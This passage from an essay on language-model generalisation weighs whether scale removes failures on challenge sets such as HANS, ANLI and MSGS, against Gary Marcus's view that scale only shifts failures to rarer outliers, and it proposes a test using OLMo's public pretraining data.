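This evidence could mean that scale steadily removes the failures. The smaller BERT got 16% of HANS's invalid lexical overlap pairs right in 2019, and GPT-4 later got all of them right without fine-tuning. OLMo 3 32B scored 10 points higher on ANLI than the 7B version, which was trained on the same data. More pretraining text also made models more likely to choose a grammatical rule in MSGS, though Springer and colleagues found that very long pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune.

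The other reading is that scale only moves the failures to rarer cases. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends a strong form of this view in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*. He argues that neural networks generalise to examples close to their training data but fail on outliers, and that this has been true since the 1990s. His favourite example is the English past tense. Someone who knows the rule of adding *-ed* can apply it to a newly invented verb, even one unlike any familiar verb. Marcus thinks neural networks have no good way to learn rules that general, and that more data will not give them one.

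The reversal curse fits Marcus's view well, since the models failed to apply a simple general rule to new facts. The results on HANS fit it less well, because later models classified many of its invalid pairs correctly even though those pairs were outliers relative to MNLI. Marcus could reply that the later models had trained on far more text, so the pairs were no longer outliers for them. But he gives no measure of how far from the training data an example has to be to count as an outlier, so this can be decided after seeing whether a model got the example right.

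Neither interpretation explains why the same model can pass or fail depending on how people adapt it. GPT-3.5's accuracy on invalid lexical overlap pairs fell from 84% to 39% when its prompt included three ordinary MNLI examples, even though its size and pretraining stayed the same.

Researchers could test this more directly with a model whose pretraining text is public, such as OLMo. They could count how often each construction in a challenge set occurs in that text, then compare the errors of the model's smaller and larger versions. The larger version should improve on rare constructions as well as common ones if scale removes failures in general, but should still make errors on the rarest ones if Marcus is right.
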